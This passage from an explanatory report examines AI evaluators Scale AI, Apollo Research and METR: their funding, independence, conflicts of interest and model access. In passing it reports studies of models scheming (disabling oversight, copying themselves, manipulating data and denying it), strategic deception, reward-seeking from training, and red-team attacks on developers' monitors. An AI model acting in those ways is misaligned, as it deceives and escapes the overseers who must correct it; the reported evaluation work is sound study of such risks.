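Scale cut 14% of its workforce about a month after the deal. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reported a further round that removed dozens of jobs from the team serving frontier developers, while business and government contracts were helping to lift projected revenue above $1 billion for the year. In May 2026, the Defense Department signed one of those contracts, a $500 million agreement for data analysis and decision support that was five times the size of one from the previous September (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*). Scale AI's web page *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* still claims that 90% of the world's leading generative AI developers "are powered by Scale", without defining "leading" or explaining whether former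 customers count.

### What the agreement produced

On 28 October 2026, after more than 20 months, Scale published its first result under the agreement. DualChem is a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

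Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

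This public information is useful and relates to danger more directly than the mathematics and coding tests in the original plan. But the reported findings are about the models' answers, and only an uplift study could show how much those answers would help a novice.

Scale also keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy in that respect, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions favour one company's models. Because Scale sells training data too, it would have to keep its testers well apart from that business, and buyers have to trust that it does.

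Scale ran the DualChem benchmark on many models, whereas under the service announced in 2025, a developer would commission an assessment of its own model. By early December 2026 neither Scale nor the government appeared to have published any such assessment, and there is no public evidence that any developer used the service. Some assessments may exist, since the agreement let developers keep results private, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, declined to give FedScoop details of other work with the centre.

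Large developers continued to deal with the government directly, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did in their May 2026 agreements.

### Whether governments should build their own tests

Scale's case for private testing was largely about cost. The company argued in 2025 that without it, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and would still not meet demand. The American centre's budget of $10 million a year, a little over 1% of Scale's 2024 revenue, lends this some support. A body of that size cannot test every model that small companies want checked, and it would be wasteful for a dozen governments to run the same test.

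The case for governments having their own testers rests partly on access. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and NIST (2026) noted that the May agreements allow testing in classified settings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). His point about clearances applies less to Scale than to most assessors, because Scale already handles classified data for the Pentagon. The stronger objection to relying on contractors is that a government with no testers of its own cannot tell whether a contractor's test is any good.

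Parts of the American government have moved towards government-run testing. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models on data that only it holds. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to write the federal AI security centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

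Government testing has its own problems with independence. Former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that findings might be softened to suit the industry. The centre had also lost two directors that year, the first within days of being hired. A private assessor could be more useful to the public than a government one if it published all its findings and the government one published none.

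The two sides are closer than Scale's original argument suggests. By October 2026, Fenkell was telling FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely available ones. Fenkell also said that governments should interpret the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could easily build such tests in any field officials cared about. Under that arrangement, governments would still make the judgements, but a company like Scale would have the contract to build the tests.

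### Official selection as a selling point

Scale began to advertise its selection immediately. An entry dated 10 February 2025 in Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* refers to "AISI-approved AI model evaluations", although the partners had only just announced that they would develop the tests together. The company also advertises on its sales page that the White House selected its red-teaming product for public assessments of leading models.

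"Approved" overstates what happened. The legal basis is a research and development agreement, a common way for federal agencies and companies to work together. Fenkell traced the idea to Scale's early dealings with the institute. A hospital choosing a chatbot can reasonably infer from the agreement that government scientists thought Scale had useful skills, but not that anyone compared Scale with other assessors for independence or examined its finances as an accreditation body would.

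The institute also chose Scale before Meta bought its stake, so it cannot have weighed the effect of that purchase. After the purchase, in October 2025, Scale AI (2025) announced a partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute to develop benchmarks and standards and to inform how the country carries out its main AI law. The Korean institute evidently still wanted Scale's expertise, but a company can be a valuable research partner and still be a poor choice to judge its own shareholder.

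Anthropic has since published stricter criteria. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally, though Anthropic has business ties with Accenture, one of its evaluators. The equity rule would not cover Scale's situation, because there the developer owns part of the evaluator. The dependence rule might, but to tell, outsiders would need to know how much of Scale's revenue comes from each developer.

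The hospital would do better to ask Scale directly whether it supplied training data for the chatbot, how much the developer pays it each year, and whether the developer can stop a bad report from reaching customers. Under the 2025 agreement, a developer could withhold a bad report even from the government.

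## Apollo Research's change from non-profit to company

Apollo Research began as a non-profit, whereas Scale AI was already a company when it began advising governments. Apollo advised governments and tested models for more than two and a half years before it became a company with investors and a product. It opened in London in May 2023 with a team of eight who wanted to detect scheming, in which an AI model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was its fiscal sponsor, which let Apollo take donations before it had a legal organisation of its own.

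In its founding announcement, Apollo Research offered technical help to officials drafting rules for AI audits. According to its first-year review, it then built a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, in which a language model deceived its user when put under pressure (Apollo Research, 2024).

### What Apollo asked governments to do

In early 2024 Apollo answered a NIST request for advice on testing the most capable models. Much of its 16-page reply is a guide to running an evaluation. Apollo says evaluators should first define the behaviour they fear and how it could cause harm, and ask outsiders to criticise the definition. They should then write varied scenarios that have only that behaviour in common. For example, a test for violent language that uses only angry text may measure anger instead. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so evaluators should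 repeat each test with different phrasings. They should also look for other explanations of the result and invite outside review if it is safe to publish.

Apollo used its own work as an example of looking for other explanations. In its deception experiment, it had given the model a scratchpad to reason in. The researchers worried that the scratchpad had prompted the model to play the part of a deceiver, so they ran another experiment without it.

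Apollo also said in its reply that an ordinary customer's access is enough for some tests, but that evaluators sometimes need a version without safeguards to tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or merely refuses. Apollo wanted independent testers to be neither employees of the developer nor "otherwise beholden" to it. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticised how much of the safety work Boeing had done itself.

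Apollo asked NIST to set minimum rules for reporting evaluations, so that readers could compare them, and to lead work on international standards for the most capable models. It wanted accreditation to be mandatory for evaluators, as it is for the bodies that approve medical devices for the EU market. It also wanted a government agency to collect reports of accidents and near misses, partly to find out which evaluators had failed to spot a danger.

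Apollo made similar requests to other governments. Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* lists meetings with officials at the EU AI Office, the UK institute, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the UN's advisory body on AI. *About Apollo* adds the US Congress, where Apollo's research entered the official record. Apollo told these officials that evaluations alone cannot show that a system is safe. It asked for whistleblower channels, a code of conduct for evaluators and, eventually, their certification. Apollo names no rule that resulted from the meetings, so they show its access to officials more clearly than its influence on policy.

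More outside testing would bring any evaluator more business. But Apollo also asked for public records of missed dangers, even though these could lose it customers.

### Testing models for developers

Apollo's best-known early test was of OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024. Researchers gave the model a goal and tools, then let it discover that its goal conflicted with someone else's. They watched whether it would switch off the system overseeing it, try to copy itself elsewhere or manipulate data, and whether it would deny doing so when asked. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that o1 could do basic scheming of this kind and sometimes did.

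OpenAI included the findings in o1's system card, and on the same day Apollo published its own paper on six frontier models, which let readers compare o1 with the others. Several models could scheme when the researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The experiment therefore showed what o1 could do with such nudging, but gave little indication of how often it would deceive an ordinary user.

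By July 2026, Apollo had listed 16 sets of tests for developers' system cards. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo does not publish its revenue from each developer, but by this count it relies heavily on OpenAI for its testing work.

The published findings include some that a developer would not welcome. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. In February 2026, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal is useful to readers because it stops a developer from presenting an inconclusive test as a clean result. But other unwelcome findings may have stayed private, as with New York's hiring audits.

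### How the conversion worked

Apollo's founders had considered a commercial form from the start. In 2023 they listed paid audits, red teaming and tools for examining models' internal workings as possible sources of income. They preferred philanthropic or public money, and warned that trying to maximise profits from such services would create "obvious perverse incentives".

On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It gave three reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was outgrowing what it thought a non-profit could meet. It believed safety work needed to grow much larger, which would be easier as a company. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

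The new company first had to obtain the non-profit's intellectual property. Charity law generally prevents a non-profit from giving such assets to private owners, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value them and paid the non-profit the assessed price. It published neither the price nor the valuer's name, so outsiders cannot judge whether the non-profit got a good deal. When it announced the change, Apollo had not decided the non-profit's future, but said the remaining money would go towards the same mission, for example by supporting the wider evaluation field.

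Apollo also raised a seed round (early investment in a start-up) to pay for product development. The investment firm 50Y led the round, and nine others joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. None of the named investors was a frontier developer, and Apollo did not announce the amount. Philanthropists would continue to fund part of the governance work and some of the research, and a separate team would turn research into products.

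Apollo then reserved two board seats, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors". These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time, so there would be a second mission director only if the board grew to six.

### What the legal form requires

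In its announcement, Apollo did not name the state where it incorporated. Delaware is the most common choice for start-ups, and its law shows how the form usually works. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation must name a specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The company must report to its shareholders on its progress at least every two years.

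The board decides how to balance these aims. If a developer offered Apollo a lucrative contract that might compromise its judgement, the directors could refuse because they thought the mission mattered more, or accept because the money would pay for research. Courts will generally uphold either decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake in it.

Members of the public cannot sue the company for neglecting its purpose, and shareholders of a private company can sue only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. The law does not require the company to publish its report or have an outsider check it. The board and shareholders can also vote to turn the company into an ordinary corporation. The form therefore does little to make directors turn down profitable work, although it protects those who want to.

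### The case for selling safety products

The simplest argument for going commercial is that a company can raise money faster than a charity can usually win grants. Testing advanced models takes a great deal of computing power, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that larger cybersecurity tests were becoming too expensive for some evaluators. However, more investment would not solve the problem of limited access to models. Testers also told Axios that developers sometimes gave them days with a new model instead of weeks.

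Customers also provide evidence that laboratory tests lack. Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. In a real company, these agents encounter unusual files, conflicting instructions and impatient users, so they fail in ways that test designers may not have imagined. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes an intended cycle in which researchers build a monitor, the product team deploys it, customers' experience improves it, and Apollo publishes what it learns so that AI developers can improve their own monitors.

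Whether this change reduces extreme risks depends on how closely the failures customers pay to prevent resemble those Apollo was founded to study. A company will readily pay for a tool that stops an agent from leaking its passwords. It has less reason to pay for protection against a model that behaves well for months and then sabotages the training of its successor. If the same methods catch both, sales of the first kind of protection will fund progress on the second, but if they don't, customers' requests will shift staff towards ordinary software security. Apollo has published work on both kinds of failure but has yet to show that success with one helps with the other.

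Another objection is that good monitors make coding agents safe enough for more companies to use, which increases AI developers' income and could speed up the development of riskier models. This effect is probably small, because the developers employ hundreds of people to make their agents more useful and are building their own monitors. It would be a bigger concern if companies came to need Apollo's products to use the most powerful systems.

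### Judging companies that may also be customers

Suppose the company that develops a hospital's chatbot pays Apollo to monitor the company's coding agents, then hires Apollo to test the chatbot for deception. Apollo could lose both contracts if its report is critical.

The example is realistic because Apollo said in January 2026 that its product team would prioritize companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and frontier developers do both. Apollo has not announced a sale of Watcher to any developer whose models it tests, but its published rules would allow one.

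Apollo Research published its rules on conflicts of interest two months before it became a company, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate, at least until the field finds better ways of funding evaluators. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's result, and it takes no grants or investments from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

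These are useful protections against direct bribery and personal gain. A developer could not offer a bonus for a favourable report or buy shares in Apollo, as Meta did in Scale AI. But a software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment, and Apollo could fear losing one even if the price did not depend on its findings. In autumn 2026, a group of evaluators proposed a stricter standard for assessors who work inside developers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they argued in an open letter that such assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

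Selling monitors also gives Apollo a reason to be too harsh. Its product, Watcher, blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have built systems that do much the same job, called "auto mode" and "auto-review" respectively. According to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, Apollo tried to defeat both in 2026, auto mode in a pilot it reported in July and auto-review in September. It was therefore looking for weaknesses in alternatives to its own product. A damaging report might help sell Watcher, and even an accurate one could teach Apollo's product team something.

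A reader cannot know which of the two pressures was stronger in a given report, so the pressures do not cancel out. Apollo worked with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found, which counts in its favour because the fixes make the rival product better. Apollo has also said it will move away from this kind of test towards broader work inside developers.

The product team is only partly separate, which limits the protection it gives. Watcher's developers work in a monitoring team with a research half and a product half, and Apollo wants the two halves to share ideas. The staff who test models for scheming work in a different team, which helps. But Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, is responsible for the whole company and is also listed on its staff page under "Monitoring & Product". Apollo could strengthen the separation by publishing which developers buy its products, how much they pay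 and who approves an evaluation of a customer.

### The pressure to grow

Venture investors usually expect a few of their companies to grow enough to make up for the many that fail. An evaluator can add only so many tests a year, because each needs skilled staff and a developer's cooperation, while software can reach thousands of customers. Investors would therefore have good reason to favour Apollo's Watcher software over evaluations if the two competed for funding, even if no one asked Apollo to soften a report.

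Apollo chose investors who, it says, understand its mission. This may help at first, but it does not bind later investors, who may want more control. The mission directors are also a minority on the board. They have one vote in three on the original board, which would fall to one in five when the board has five seats, then rise to two in six when the second mission seat is added. Apollo has announced no veto for them. A mission director can object, ask difficult questions or resign publicly, but cannot block a decision alone. In January Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

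In May 2026, within four months of the conversion, Apollo called evaluations the second priority of its scheming research. They had been the first priority, but Apollo replaced them with basic research on how scheming arises, saying that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. The change is weak evidence of commercial pressure, since basic research has no obvious buyer. Apollo continued to test new models for OpenAI and Meta.

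Apollo would have faced pressure to please developers even as a non-profit. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the non-profit METR, told Axios that evaluators depend on developers to grant access voluntarily and so "have to stay on their good side". Product sales could make Apollo more independent, provided that the customers are not the developers it tests. If it earned most of its income from banks and software companies that use Watcher, it could better afford to lose OpenAI as a client.

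### What Apollo has done since

Apollo launched Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, a networking company whose software collects the records of a customer's AI agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes two modes, one that searches past sessions for problems and another that follows agents as they work. At launch, Watcher looked for more than 20 kinds of failure, including deception and ignored instructions. Apollo later made it free for anyone to install, and teams that want to run it on their own servers can contact the company (Apollo Research, *Watcher is now self-serve*). Apollo says in a recruitment notice that "many organizations" use Watcher, but it has given no customer numbers or sales figures. Because the basic version is free, the number of users would reveal little about income.

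The company still publishes research that developers might find uncomfortable. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that the kind of training used on commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever their grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* includes another paper, dated 3 December, on why some traits become more common during training.

Apollo's advice to governments has also grown. Charlotte Stix, its head of governance, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In May Apollo announced an office in Washington, and in September its chief executive, Hobbhahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. This testimony is consistent with Apollo's 2023 promise to make it widely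 known if its methods proved inadequate.

Apollo's advice to governments now involves a conflict of interest that did not exist in 2024. Apollo said that its Washington office would work on government procurement, among other subjects. Because it sells monitoring tools, Apollo would benefit if agencies began to require monitoring of the AI agents they buy. Its published conflict-of-interest rules deal with the companies it evaluates and have no specific provision for this. Officials can still use Apollo's expertise, but they should also ask for evidence from people who do not sell such tools.

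Apollo Research's largest project since the conversion began with an agreement in November 2026. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had argued in September that outsiders need such access because testing only a finished model misses dangers that arise earlier. It had also published principles for embedded evaluations.

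The staff will see much more than Apollo's earlier testers did, including training data and unfinished versions of models. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that OpenAI must approve the models, periods and questions they examine, and chooses which employees they can interview. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons such as security or trade secrets, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

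Apollo will publish two reports on its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the project but argued that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mikita Balesni, one of Apollo's first researchers, later worked at OpenAI and asked colleagues there why outside assessors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's promise.

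OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the reports. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo kept the right to explain how any such limit affects its conclusions, so readers should at least learn where evidence is missing.

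## METR, an evaluator that takes no fees from AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests models for some of the same developers as Apollo but charges them nothing. Its staff study whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donors pay for almost all of this work, so METR has no fee to lose if a developer dislikes a report. But it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, and some of its staff are close to people who work at those companies.

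### From informal trials to government advice

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate non-profit in December 2023. It had already tried its methods with OpenAI and Anthropic on models including GPT-4 and Claude. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these trials should not be considered audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the developers, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect a model's release.

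METR was also advising governments by then. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, includes a June 2023 reply to a US consultation on AI accountability, 2024 comments on drafts from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, and a March 2025 response to the White House science office. METR also joined the NIST consortium and works with the UK institute. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents.

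METR has also influenced the rules developers set for themselves. In September 2023 it described the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability. Many developers, including Anthropic, have since adopted such policies. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it is partly judging a system it helped invent, so it knows the weak points well but may be slow to conclude that the whole approach is failing.

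### Who pays for the work

METR's first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Later donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it bars donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This is stricter than Apollo's policy, which rules out grants and investments from the companies it evaluates but allows fees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, linked the policy to METR's need for independence and trust. She also wrote that the work is expensive because METR has to compete on pay for researchers who could otherwise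 work for AI developers. METR needs these researchers, she said, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a donor to METR, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR describes the EU contract as a small part of its income.

Donors can also influence an evaluator. People who fund an organisation that looks for catastrophic risks probably already think those risks are serious, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing might struggle to raise its next grant. METR's funding protects it from developers' pressure for favourable results, but may still give it a financial reason to find risks.

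### Access, free computing and friendships

METR does well on financial independence, which means that an assessor loses no income when a developer dislikes its findings. It does poorly on independent access, which means that the developer cannot stop the work by refusing access. By its own account, METR also has gaps in social independence, which is harder to define but roughly means that the people doing the assessment have no friends, partners or likely employers among those they are judging.

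METR acknowledged in disclosures reported by NPR that it has an incentive to keep relations with developers "cordial" because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that developers supplied free computing credits for its research during its early trials. It still receives what it calls significant free tokens, the units by which developers measure and charge for use of their models.

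METR cannot test a model without running it, so accepting some free tokens from AI developers is unavoidable. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. It does not give their value in its funding statement, so readers cannot tell how much METR would lose if a developer withdrew them.

METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts staff from some AI developers. METR disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project requires against possible bias.

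An outright ban on such ties would be hard to apply. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that assessors need expertise and will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. That is a good reason to tolerate former colleagues on a team, but a weaker one for letting someone assess a partner's employer, since METR could assign someone else.

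### The October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it called Model 2. One part covered misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. The report was 186 pages long and also covered automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

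In the misalignment argument of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about would probably cause little harm, and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. If it has missed such misalignment, it says, its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. These claims partly support one another, because misalignment matters less if a model cannot do much damage in secret.

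*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". They saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public but ran no tests of their own.

Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

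METR relied on the first claim in Anthropic's argument and had little confidence in the later ones. A conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability stops being valid as models improve. If a hospital's chatbot were safe mainly because it could not yet order drugs without a doctor, the hospital would need a new assessment as soon as the chatbot could do so.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, but Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed.

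### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research

In its next project, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before safety work has prepared for them. METR had much better access this time, as Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

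METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

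METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, because they had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

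Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. An assessor with access only to public models could not have made that correction.

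METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she did not present this as METR's formal finding (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

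Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR used the right it had kept to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and admitted that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

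Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety argument that METR itself might accept. The drawback is that other assessors cannot repeat the calculation. They also cannot use it to compare Anthropic with its rivals, because the assessment covers only Anthropic and relies partly on the company's own index.

METR has tried to make its work more comparable elsewhere. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer periodically and combine the results into a public picture of the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot it then ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

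### An evaluator in talks about a job

METR disclosed that one of the evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) used this case to criticise AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators. Its checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so METR could truthfully answer "No".

The timing made the conflict worse. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so someone hoping to join could gain from a higher share price as well as from Anthropic's goodwill. There is no public evidence that the evaluator softened the assessment, and colleagues also worked on it. But readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to rely on the judgement of the people who did, and one of them had a personal reason to please Anthropic.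 METR's rule against taking developers' money did not cover this conflict, but removing the evaluator from the project when the talks began would have prevented it.

Staff also move from AI companies to METR. Bak-Coleman points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. With a similar rule for evaluators, readers would at least know which evaluators used to work for the company being assessed.

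### How much criticism has survived

METR has criticized Anthropic more openly than its dependence on the company alone would suggest. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then released both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and explained the differences. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR also announced.

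METR did not lose its access over any of this. On 15 October, five days before the critical misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-level access and could publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

METR has not yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which would be telling a developer on the eve of a share sale that its models were too dangerous to use. In both autumn reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Even the finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled was mixed news for the company, since investors may welcome faster progress even if it worries safety researchers. The claims that the public report understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold are better evidence of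 independence, because they cast doubt on the company's candour and judgement.

The reviews also have a selection problem, because a developer more secretive than Anthropic might never have commissioned one. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but let it appear, which counts in its favour. After an earlier review, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

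### The critics and METR's position

The most widely read attack on METR concerned its donors. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass argued that METR ultimately relied on Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, whose philanthropic money includes a stake in Anthropic. The post drew nearly five million views. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass traced the money through two organisations linked to Moskovitz, Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not check the claim. *Forbes* had put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

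Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in a foundation and brought no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to that organisation. Even so, a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away if Anthropic prospers. The link to METR is less clear, because METR's public list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving but also refers to pooled funds and "many others". Protos also annualised METR's recent fundraising to $142 million, which is a poor guide to its budget because donors often spread a commitment over several years.

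David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made the broader accusation in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear of AI to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour it over competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubted this and thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said. Sacks did not mention METR, but his accusation matters for METR's reputation because people who think Anthropic profits from alarm will also be suspicious of an evaluator that shares the company's concerns and has friends who work there.

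METR states publicly that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. This policy and its ban on taking developers' money rebut the charge that Anthropic pays for good reviews. The statement does not cover whether METR's donors hold shares in the companies it assesses. METR could ask its largest donors to declare such holdings, then publish their answers.

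*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) focuses on staff and authority. Under accountants' rules, auditors generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit, and Gyges thinks that standard would probably bar METR from assessing Anthropic. Gyges says METR is open about these ties but considers it too small for the job.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic, which gives METR its authority, can withdraw that authority whenever it likes. This objection would apply even if METR's staff knew nobody at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the state.

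## Faculty, Accenture and paid evaluators inside Anthropic

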